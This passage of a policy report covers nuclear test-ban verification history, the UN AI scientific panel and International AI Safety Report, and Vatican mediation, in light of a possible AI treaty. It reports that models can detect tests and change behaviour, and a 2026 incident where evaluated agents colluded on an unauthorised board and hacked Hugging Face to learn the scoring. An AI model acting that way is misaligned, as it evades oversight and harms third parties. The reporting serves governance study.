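In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without insisting on a halt to underground tests. Both sides could monitor such a ban mostly with national technical means, so neither had to admit inspectors. It would also stop most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. In Moscow the Americans made a last attempt at a complete ban and brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said their own seismologists were unavailable. After a few days the negotiators gave up on a complete ban and finished the limited treaty. Its five short articles do not mention verification.

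Domestic politics also favoured a limited treaty over a complete ban. Kennedy wanted a large majority in the Senate, and Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that senators would have approved a complete ban even if the Soviets had accepted the American terms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the limited treaty on condition that the United States continued an extensive programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests.

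Soon after the treaty was signed, seismologists solved much of the problem of telling earthquakes from explosions. They found that waves along the Earth's surface are much stronger, relative to waves through its interior, in earthquakes than in explosions. For events of magnitude 4.5 and above, they could identify about 90% as earthquakes from their depth or location at sea, and could classify the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had met the standard the United States wanted in 1963, and that the network proposed in 1958 would have done about ten times better.

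Scientific pessimism was not the only obstacle to a complete ban. Researchers published important evidence for the new method only in 1963, and senators could hardly have relied on it at once. Teller would still have worried about muffled explosions, although they proved hard to carry out. One project was supposed to take a year and $3.2 million to dig a cavity for an experiment with a yield of just 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that, and digging had not begun.

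A treaty with the magnitude limit of 4.75 would also have looked equal while holding Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones. American experts thought the limit corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmitted seismic waves better. An AI treaty that limits computation could become unequal in a similar way if one country's researchers learned to train better models with the same number of operations.

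### The Group of Scientific Experts

The idea of using existing stations instead of building a new network gained support in 1962. Alva Myrdal, who represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks, counted about 800 seismic stations worldwide and noted that many already exchanged data. She also preferred them because their scientists were used to "being subservient to nothing but truth". American and British scientists had come to Geneva that year to explain the new findings to Sweden and seven other neutral countries, which were sceptical at first but gradually came to trust them.

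On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva gave experts a more modest task by setting up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. According to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre, governments appointed the group's members to consider how countries could cooperate in detecting and identifying seismic events. Because the group did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable or how many inspections were enough, it could keep working while governments disagreed about both questions.

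The group met once or twice a year for two decades, and more than 50 countries took part. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired its 32nd session, according to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The group worked by consensus, so any delegation could hold up a report. But once the group agreed on a data format or a procedure, no participating government could easily dismiss it later as the other side's invention.

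The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts also tested its ideas. One of its reports included a preliminary operating manual for international data centres and instructions for a worldwide trial. In the first large trial, in 1984, countries exchanged brief measurements, such as the time a seismic wave reached each station. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recorded waves, so that analysts could check one another's readings. The third was meant to be realistic enough to show how a permanent system would operate, according to its plan, *GSETT 3* (1994). It began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the treaty.

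The negotiators could therefore adopt a system that was already running. Ringdal (1996) gives the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring more advanced than the other methods the treaty would use. The final design has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations that supply recordings on request. The network discussed after 1958 would also have had 170 stations, but the new one is much more sensitive. Richards and Zavales report that the primary stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, well below the signal of a normal 1-kiloton explosion.

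### The 1996 treaty and the Senate

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Its full monitoring system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they collect radioactive particles and gases. The treaty allows on-site inspections if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve. No country can veto an inspection of its own territory, whereas the United States and China could do so under Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement.

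The experts designed the system to supply evidence. The centre in Vienna distributes data and analyses to member states, and the treaty leaves them to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. This spares the technical staff from having to accuse a government of cheating, but it also means that good evidence may not lead to action.

The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that the treaty's monitoring system would detect very small or muffled tests, and they worried that the United States might one day need to test its own ageing weapons. Better seismology could ease the doubts about detection but not the worry about ageing weapons.

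More than 175 countries have ratified the CTBT, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 countries named in it have done so. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A provisional organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring network but cannot send inspectors until the treaty is in force. The network's stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

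### How independent the scientists were

Almost none of these scientists would count as independent experts in the strict sense. The Americans in 1958 came close because Washington gave them so few instructions, but they were still a government delegation. The Soviets had less freedom, and at one later joint research meeting their diplomats had to retract positions the scientists had taken. The members of the Group of Scientific Experts also represented countries. Svein Mykkeltveit, for example, was Norway's delegate from 1986, helped plan the third trial and advised the Norwegian foreign ministry on the test ban, according to his NORSAR biography.

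Government scientists could still produce findings that hurt their own side's case. Bethe helped present the muffling theory even though it weakened the case for a ban he supported. In 1962 a US Defense Department research programme found fewer Soviet earthquakes than American negotiators had claimed, which weakened the argument for many inspections. These findings were persuasive because other scientists could check the calculations and records. Secrecy hindered such checks in 1959, when the government kept the muffling theory classified for most of the year. As a result, critics of the proposed network could not use their best argument in public, and its supporters could not answer it.

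The Pugwash scientists could suggest a compromise more freely because they spoke for themselves, but they could not commit anyone to it. Kennedy reminded Khrushchev that the three Americans who worked on the black-box proposal were private citizens and that none of them was a seismologist. Unofficial meetings are useful for devising options, but governments have to confirm any number that comes out of them through official channels, preferably in writing.

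Jacobson and Stein also criticise the scientists who advised Eisenhower in 1958, whose hopes for a more orderly world may have affected how confidently they described the monitoring. Their precise percentages made their estimates look more certain than data from a single explosion could justify. Romney's testimony a year later was wrong in the opposite direction. A politician without scientific training would have struggled to notice either mistake, which is a reason to consult experts who disagree and to ask each of them how much data supports their estimates.

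More data eventually settled how many earthquakes resemble explosions, but no measurement could determine whether a 20% chance of catching a secret test was enough. That depended on how much one more test would help the cheater, how likely the other side was to cheat, and how much spying a country would tolerate. The Conference of Experts mixed these questions with the technical ones, while the group set up in 1976 mostly kept them apart. The 1976 group's method would suit an AI treaty in some respects, since governments could run trial exchanges of data on chips and training runs before agreeing on any limits. They could not take 20 years, because the models and chips would have changed many times by then.

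## The UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Governments chose most of the scientists who worked on the nuclear test ban, and many represented their countries. Experts in two newer initiatives assess AI as individuals. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the United Nations appointed its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. Both summarise research for governments without recommending policy, and both depend heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose.

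### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the panel and set its rules. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them. He had to balance regions, sexes and levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees were ineligible. The 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

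Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. They also promised not to take instructions about their panel work from any government or other source. UNMOVIC's inspectors in Iraq worked under a similar rule.

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, according to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. But when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and two against, according to the UN summary of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 countries did not vote. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies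 in Europe and Asia voted in favour, Newsday reported. So did most developing countries that took part, and the bloc that includes China regretted that a vote had been held.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. It abstained because the Assembly voted on the whole list, and Ukraine could not reject him without rejecting the other 39.

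The panel includes two American university professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two Chinese members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. None of the four represents a government, so the American scientists could join despite the US government's objection. But the objection meant that the panel started work without the support of one of the two governments that would have to lead a treaty.

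### What the panel has published

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail.

Much of the report is about development, health, education and languages, but several findings are directly relevant to a treaty. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. These figures support the idea that the two governments could limit most frontier development if they could control their own companies.

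The safety findings are less encouraging for anyone hoping to verify a treaty by testing models. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Developers set their own danger thresholds, and no outside body checks them. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, will follow instructions. It also found that no reliable methods yet exist for keeping control over highly autonomous systems.

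The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can issue shorter "thematic briefs" between its annual reports. It published the first on 21 September, about AI agents that had broken out of a test at OpenAI that summer. The accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that three conditions for losing control were present at once. The agents had a goal their makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

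### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a series of reports on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which was published in February. Its advisory panel had one representative nominated by each of 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The experts had full discretion over the content.

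The 2026 edition describes fast but uneven progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad while failing at some much simpler tasks. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong rules, but those that wait for solid evidence may act too late.

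Time magazine reported that Britain, China and the European Union backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but that the United States declined to back it after supporting the first. Backing the report did not mean agreeing with every sentence, since governments had no power over the wording. The American refusal still matters politically, because an American negotiator who cited the report would be relying on a document that their own government had chosen not to support.

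Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The panel's July report cites the International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for several of its statements about safety testing. Agreement between the two bodies on these points is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Who may change the text

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists write reports of many hundreds of pages, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

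| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair leads the writers, and governments nominate advisers | A leadership that governments elect, largely from governments' nominees |
| Who may change the text | The members | The experts | Scientists for the full report, governments for the summary |
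| Time needed | Three months for the first report, then yearly | About a year | Six to seven years for a full cycle |

Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss a finding later, because its own delegates have accepted the sentence. The Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on the test ban by consensus, gained the same advantage. But approval is slow, and it gives governments a chance to weaken findings they dislike. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that approval has also become harder as climate change has become more political.

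Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how governments argued over this choice. The developing countries wanted some influence over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might interfere. The compromise was a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should settle disagreements, review drafts or choose evidence. The IPCC's member governments set such rules for it, but the AI panel has to write its own.

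For AI, the richer countries probably had the better argument. A six-year assessment would be badly out of date by the time it was published, and a hostile government could have used an approval session to stall the first report. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings. Negotiators could reduce that problem by asking both delegations to agree on a short list of facts before bargaining starts, without reopening the experts' report.

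### What a treaty drafter could use

A drafter could take some definitions directly from the panel. The September brief defines loss of control as a situation where humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. A treaty could use this definition to describe the danger it is meant to prevent, but not as a legal trigger, because someone would have to decide how often a system may disobey before control stops being reliable. The July report says human oversight does not yet exist as a measurable requirement, so drafters have no accepted test to put in the text.

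Neither body proposes a numerical limit like the 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could not recommend such a limit. It could still estimate how capable a model trained with that much computation would be, or how quickly better methods would make the limit obsolete. The panel says it is ready to take on new tasks from member states. Questions this narrow would suit it and would let it avoid the political judgements that troubled the 1958 test ban conference.

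The founding resolution confines the panel to the non-military domain, which is a more serious obstacle. The panel takes this to exclude autonomous weapons and, where it concerns the military, the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. A treaty on the most capable AI could hardly leave out the data centres of armed forces and intelligence services. Its drafters would need other experts for the clauses on these data centres, probably people with security clearances, who would be harder to call independent.

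### When the evidence belongs to the companies

Governments agreed more easily on keeping AI companies at a distance from the panel than on the role of governments themselves. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists a laboratory head at Microsoft, a research leader at Google DeepMind, a research director at Meta and the chief scientist of Salesforce. Their promise to take no instructions also applies to their employers, but they still have an employee's interest in the company's success.

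Excluding everyone who works in the industry would also remove people who know how companies build AI systems. Before the UN settled the rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested, as a compromise, that companies advise through a separate council and that each working group include at most three experts with ties to industry. The final resolution contains neither measure and relies instead on disclosure and a limit of two members per affiliation.

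People outside the UN cannot easily check whether the panel's disclosure of interests works. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had published no declarations of members' interests. The panel's report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but does not give the amounts or conditions of their donations. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a committee review its declarations in confidence. Tucker and the co-authors, one of whom had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, stressed that they had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

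In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not show that anyone altered a finding. But the panel's only power is its reputation, and publishing the declarations of interest would burden it very little.

Scientists with no ties to industry, however, have trouble getting the facts. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that companies design most safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers decide to share. Some methods of looking for hidden dangerous behaviour require access to a model's internal workings, which companies rarely give outsiders. None of the panel's members lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic, so even those from industry have no obvious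 inside knowledge of two of the leading developers.

The panel can therefore be independent of the companies and still depend on their evidence. Tucker and colleagues think it did not deal with this openly enough. They argue that the panel warns against relying on developers' own assessments but then bases many of its statements about AI's abilities on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. One of their examples is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. METR does not sell models, but it needs companies' cooperation for some of its work, so the criticism has some force in this case too.

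Company employees can supply knowledge that no panel has. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers work for the companies whose conduct is in question, so they are not independent experts, but their position makes them more credible on this subject because many were asking for limits on their own employers. Because the letter is an appeal, not a set of findings, a negotiator could learn from it that many insiders are worried, but not how fast automated research is moving or which limit would slow it.

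### What METR learned from the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its findings the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

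Outsiders would have struggled to learn this without access to OpenAI's side of the incident. Hugging Face could examine what the intruders did on its own systems, but not how hundreds of agents had organised beforehand. A government watching the data centre by satellite would have seen nothing unusual. With access, a small independent organisation could count the agents, reconstruct how they worked together and offer an explanation within weeks.

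The explanation is less certain than the counts. Investigators can read what an agent wrote while it was reasoning, but the UN panel cautions that this text is useful only if it faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision, so METR was right to describe the motive as apparent.

Experts disagree about what the incident means. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the UN panel of presenting a company's failure as a technical mystery. They want more attention to ordinary corporate liability and less to the abstract risk of losing control. The panel had already acknowledged the simpler explanation, writing in its announcement that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". But it is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals,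 knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

METR's findings fit both explanations. OpenAI failed to keep the agents apart, and the agents took advantage of that failure for a purpose nobody had given them. The emphasis matters to a treaty drafter because the two problems call for different clauses. Each country could require better isolation and liability for damage under its own laws. If the training methods are at fault, a treaty might have to restrict training, since an agent built in one country can attack computers in another.

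METR also had no right to demand access without OpenAI's permission, and a company with more to hide could refuse or hand over only part of its records. An AI treaty could require developers to preserve their records after a serious incident and open them to outside investigators by a fixed deadline. The investigators would need a say in which records they see. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September places no such duty on developers.

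### Whether the panels come too late

Critics can fairly say that neither body has any power, since neither can inspect a laboratory, stop a training run or require a government to read its reports. The UN panel's official assessments must synthesise existing studies and cannot include original research. A study takes months to design and publish, and the panel then needs time to assess it, so the panel's annual report will often describe models that companies have already replaced.

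The UN responds that governments should act before the science is complete. "Do not wait," Secretary-General António Guterres told them when he presented the July report (UN, 2026). The panel can also publish findings without waiting for its annual report. Its brief on the Hugging Face break-in appeared about two months after the event, although Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

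Supporters also think shared evidence is useful even without enforcement power. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* argues that lasting agreements need a shared scientific foundation, and gives aviation as an example. The panel's co-chairs call their report a common baseline for all governments, including those with no AI industry, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. This would matter most to countries outside a treaty led by Washington and Beijing, because they could use the panel's work to judge terms they had not helped to write.

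The Group of Scientific Experts shaped the 1996 test ban treaty without any power over its negotiators, but it had real seismic stations for its trials. The UN panel has no equivalent source of data. Neither do the International Dialogues on AI Safety, though their scientists can at least propose red lines. Governments that want similar help with AI would have to let experts test frontier models, or publish the results of their own tests.

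The panel's evidence may inform an intergovernmental text in 2027. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May. The chairs of that meeting will consult governments on non-binding "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms, or whether to continue the panel, at the session that begins in September 2027.

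## The Holy See as mediator and as negotiator: the Beagle Channel and the International Criminal Court

The scientists on the UN panel can inform negotiators but have no vote on a treaty. Governments have given the Holy See larger roles, accepting it as a mediator and admitting it to some conferences as a negotiating party. From 1979 to 1984 it mediated a border dispute over which Argentina and Chile had nearly gone to war. In 1998 it helped to write the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. It had its own positions to defend in those negotiations, and it met much more opposition than it had as a mediator.

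### The crisis of December 1978

Argentina and Chile agreed in 1881 that Chile would own the islands south of the Beagle Channel, near the tip of South America. Their treaty did not specify where the channel ended in the east, so both countries claimed three small islands there, Picton, Nueva and Lennox. The islands were barren, but they became more valuable as the law of the sea began to allow each country an economic zone up to 200 miles from its coast. In 1977 a British arbitration awarded all three to Chile. Argentina declared the award void in January 1978.

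Argentina and Chile both had military governments, and both mobilised fully when direct talks failed at the end of October 1978. Drawing on interviews with negotiators, Laudy reports in *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* that on 12 December the two foreign ministers took only minutes to agree that the Pope should mediate. President Jorge Videla of Argentina approved the choice, but later that day the junta stripped him of his authority. According to one report, Argentina planned to invade the islands on 22 December but postponed the invasion by a day because of bad weather.

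John Paul II had been pope for only two months. His ambassador in Buenos Aires had told him about the planned invasion, but he apparently thought he could wait until after Christmas to act. Then the US ambassador to Chile learned from American intelligence that an attack was imminent and warned the Vatican. On 23 December the Pope told both governments that he was sending a personal envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samorè. This warning may have brought the Pope's intervention forward by a few crucial days.

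Every negotiator Laudy interviewed believed that the two countries would have gone to war without the Pope. The negotiators had some reason to exaggerate the danger because they helped resolve the dispute, but the reports of an invasion order support their view.

### How Samorè's team worked

Samorè reached Buenos Aires on 26 December and told reporters that he was neither an arbiter nor a mediator, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Vatican in bid to end Beagle row*. He had come to offer "good offices", which meant helping the two governments communicate. He crossed the Andes four times and spent about equal time with each president. His later visits to Chile had almost no substance, according to the Chilean foreign minister, but they kept up the appearance of neutrality.

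The foreign ministers of Argentina and Chile signed an agreement in Uruguay on 8 January 1979. The United Nations' *Act of Montevideo* (1979) records that they asked the Holy See to guide their negotiations and help them seek a settlement. Both governments declared their "readiness to consider" its ideas, but did not promise to accept them. That freedom to refuse made mediation tolerable to Argentina, which had just lost a binding arbitration.

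Samorè also got a promise that neither government had planned to make. When the ministers arrived to sign, he showed them an additional text that committed both states to renounce force and gradually return to the military situation of early 1977. He had held it back until then because he feared that hardliners in the Argentine armed forces would reject the whole agreement. The Argentines deliberated for a long time and then accepted it. An envoy with less authority might have lost the agreement by surprising them.

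The mediation began in Rome that May. *40 años de la firma del Tratado de Paz y Amistad* (Candioti and Skoknic, 2025) contains the recollections of an Argentine and a Chilean negotiator. Candioti remembers that only five churchmen conducted the mediation over the years: the Pope, two cardinals and two monsignors.

Samorè usually met the delegations separately. He pressed each one on its position and where it might give way, but passed on very little to the other side and removed any inflammatory language first. No concession would bind a country until it signed a final treaty. The delegates could therefore be fairly candid with him without weakening their position. Both governments agreed to keep the talks secret and to speak publicly only through joint announcements.

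He started with navigation and fishing rights because he expected them to be easier than the islands. He kept Antarctica off the agenda, along with the Strait of Magellan, where the two countries had another boundary dispute. He told the delegates that the talks would need "a bottle of wisdom, a barrel of prudence, and an ocean of patience". In May 1980 he moved on to the islands, and each delegation then drafted two rounds of proposals for a complete settlement. The proposals had no common ground, because Chile would not give up any island and Argentina would not settle without getting some.

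### The papal proposal

On 12 December 1980 the Pope gave the foreign ministers his own proposal. In *Discurso de Juan Pablo II a las delegaciones de los gobiernos*, John Paul II (1980) described it as suggestions and advice, and said that nobody should accuse the delegates of neglecting their countries' interests if they changed their positions. This gave both governments some protection against critics at home.

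The judges in the British arbitration had answered a narrow legal question, but a mediator was free to offer one country the islands and compensate the other at sea. Under the proposal, Chile would keep every island, while Argentina would get navigation rights and a token presence on some of the islands. *El Tratado de Paz y Amistad entre Chile y Argentina*, by the former Chilean ambassador Pinochet de la Barra (1985), describes that presence in detail. Argentina could maintain navigation aids on two islets and help run air traffic control on Nueva, and bishops from both countries would build a shrine on Horn Island.

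The two countries would also share the resources of an area called the Sea of Peace. Pinochet de la Barra describes it as a strip reaching six miles on either side of the new maritime boundary. Laudy calls the area vast, and so does Skoknic, who took part in the negotiations.

Chile accepted within a month. Its negotiators had decided to keep the islands and be flexible about the sea, so the proposal gave them what they most wanted, although they had doubts about the sharing arrangements.

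Argentina never formally replied to the proposal. Its negotiators never seriously considered accepting it, but their government did not want to say no to the Pope. In March 1981 it sent the Vatican a note objecting that Argentina would receive no islands and that Chile would extend too far into the Atlantic. The junta was also divided, and its more moderate members feared that officers below them would treat any concession to Chile as weakness and remove them. Videla had reportedly justified the planned invasion in 1978 by saying that extremists would replace him if he did not order it.

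### From stalemate to treaty

For the next two years Samorè worked mostly on keeping the talks going. In 1981 each country arrested officials from the other, and Argentina closed the border until the Pope appealed to both governments. In 1982 Argentina announced that it would not renew a treaty that allowed either country to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Chile might have felt forced to sue before the treaty expired, and Argentina had said it would treat a lawsuit as a cause for war. After nine months of talks, the two countries agreed to extend the treaty for this one dispute.

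Argentina's defeat in the Falklands War in June 1982 discredited the junta and its territorial ambitions. Samorè died in February 1983. That July a Chilean negotiator who happened to be in The Hague met the Argentine ambassador there, and they sketched a simpler exchange in an unofficial paper. Argentina would give up its claim to the islands and the token presence on them, and Chile would give up its share in the large Argentine part of the Sea of Peace. The two diplomats' bargain, which modified the Pope's proposal, eventually succeeded.

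Raúl Alfonsín became president of Argentina in December 1983, after promising voters he would end the conflict. The two delegations then negotiated directly, often by telephone or in South America. In June 1984 Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, presented what he called its last proposal, and both sides accepted it. They signed the treaty at the Vatican on 29 November.

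| | Papal proposal, 1980 | Treaty, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Islands | All to Chile | All to Chile |
| Argentine presence on them | Navigation aids, shared air traffic control and a joint shrine | None |
| Maritime boundary | 12 miles from the southern islands | 24 to 33 miles from them |
| Shared resources at sea | Yes | No |
| Eastern mouth of the Strait of Magellan | Left out | Settled |

The treaty's preamble, as published in the United Nations Treaty Series, takes special account of the mediator's proposal of December 1980, and another clause places the agreement under the moral protection of the Holy See.

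### How Argentines and Chileans received it

Alfonsín's party had no majority in the Argentine Senate, so he called a non-binding referendum for 25 November, four days before the signing. *El Canal Beagle y consulta popular en 1984* (Míguez, 2018) reports that turnout was 70.09% and that 82.60% voted yes, with a majority in every province. Turnout was this high even though the opposition Peronists had asked their supporters to stay at home.

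The referendum is weaker evidence of the Pope's influence. The government campaigned on a choice between democracy and dictatorship, and one of its posters showed the treaty's opponents inside a hand grenade. Many voters were also tired of war. But Míguez found that ties to the Catholic Church affected politicians in several parties. One union leader who opposed the referendum said nobody disputed the Pope's intervention.

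The Argentine Senate only narrowly approved the treaty in March 1985, by 23 votes to 22, with every Peronist present voting against. Chile's military junta ratified it the next month without consulting the public. Pinochet de la Barra complained that Chileans had learned little about the talks and had no elected parliament to speak for them. He also thought Chile had given up too much sea. In 1980, Argentine politicians had similarly accused their own government of "secret diplomacy" because it had released only part of the papal proposal. Confidentiality made the bargaining easier but made the process less legitimate.

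### Why the mediation worked

Both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic, so the mediator had followers on both sides. Samorè used the press to urge restraint and sometimes to scold the two presidents, and the Church organised peace rallies, pilgrimages and special masses. Even dictators on poor terms with the Church had to consider public opinion. Dante Caputo, Alfonsín's foreign minister, doubted that any other mediator could have restrained Argentina, although the Chilean minister from 1978 thought Switzerland might have.

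The two governments had also asked for the mediation themselves and kept the right to refuse its results. Secrecy let them explore concessions that hardliners would have attacked, although parts of the papal proposal leaked to the Argentine press within a month.

The Holy See had no claim to the islands or the sea around them, and no wish to favour either country. It could also wait, and kept the talks going for more than five years, when an elected president might have pushed for a quick success or given up after the first failure. But patience would not have been enough without the change of government in Buenos Aires. Argentine negotiators told Laudy that a settlement was not possible before then.

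The United States and China could agree to a mediator and keep the talks secret. But neither country is mostly Catholic, so the Pope could not put the same pressure on their leaders as on those of Argentina and Chile in the Beagle Channel dispute. The Holy See has no AI industry to protect, which would help it appear neutral, though recent popes have taken public positions on AI.

### Gender and forced pregnancy at the Rome conference

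In the summer of 1998 governments met in Rome to write the statute of a permanent court for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Holy See's delegation negotiated alongside those of states and cared particularly about two definitions.

The first was the meaning of "gender". The draft listed persecution on the basis of gender as a crime against humanity, so the delegates had to decide what the word covered. According to Just Security, feminist groups and some governments wanted it to mean the roles that a society assigns to men and women, while the Holy See, conservative groups and other governments insisted that it meant the two sexes. Arab states were among the Holy See's firmest allies, according to SVRI, a network for research on sexual violence. Valerie Oosterveld, a Canadian delegate, recalled that they wanted to tie the word as closely as possible to biological sex.

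The delegates settled on a definition of "gender" that both camps could accept. Article 7(3) defines it as the two sexes, male and female, "within the context of society", and a second sentence rules out any other meaning. The Holy See and its allies secured the mention of two sexes, and their opponents secured the reference to society. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, the use of deliberately vague wording that each side can read in its own way.

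Both sides have done so ever since. *Can Opposition to Homosexual/Trans Issues and Abortion be Considered a Crime*, by C-Fam, a conservative campaign group that monitors the UN, maintains that the definition is purely biological. A UN special rapporteur, one of the critics Oosterveld quotes, agreed with that reading but deplored it because it would stop the court from treating gender as a social construction. Other commentators found the wording consistent with clearer definitions that the UN already used.

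The Holy See secured the wording it wanted in 1998 but could not control how judges would apply it, and the court has read the definition broadly. In July 2025 its judges issued arrest warrants for two Taliban leaders for persecution on gender grounds. The alleged victims include women and girls, as well as people who did not conform to the Taliban's policy on gender identity or expression.

The other dispute was over forced pregnancy. During the war in Bosnia, soldiers had raped women and held them captive until it was too late for an abortion. Women's rights groups wanted the statute to name this as a separate crime. The Holy See and several Catholic and Arab governments feared that courts might use such a clause against countries that prohibit abortion. The Holy See suggested the term "forcible impregnation" instead. Its opponents objected that this term would cover the rape but not the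 captivity afterwards.

The final text kept forced pregnancy as a crime but defined it narrowly. The perpetrator must unlawfully confine a woman forcibly made pregnant, and must intend to change the ethnic composition of a population or commit another grave violation of international law. A further sentence says that the definition does not affect national laws on pregnancy. This met the Holy See's main concern. In 2021 the court convicted a Ugandan rebel commander, Dominic Ongwen, of forced pregnancy, among many other crimes.

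It is hard to say how much of this the Holy See achieved, because the Arab governments wanted similar wording and had far more votes. The Holy See never joined the court it had helped to design. A delegation at a conference that seeks consensus can win concessions in a treaty and then decline to sign it, as large states also do.

In 2019 the UN's International Law Commission dropped the definition of gender from its draft articles for a new treaty on crimes against humanity, as C-Fam's *UN May Open the Door to a Gender Extravaganza* reported with alarm. The Commission had at first copied the definition from the Rome Statute, but campaigners, several governments and UN experts asked it to leave the term undefined.

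Governments will negotiate the treaty itself at a UN conference, so the definition could still return. On 20 June 2026 the Holy See (2026) asked in a letter for it to be restored, apologising for missing the deadline for amendments. It argued that important terms in criminal law need a "clear and stable meaning". That principle is reasonable, but it is an odd reason to restore a definition that its negotiators had deliberately left ambiguous.

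### Why one church has a seat

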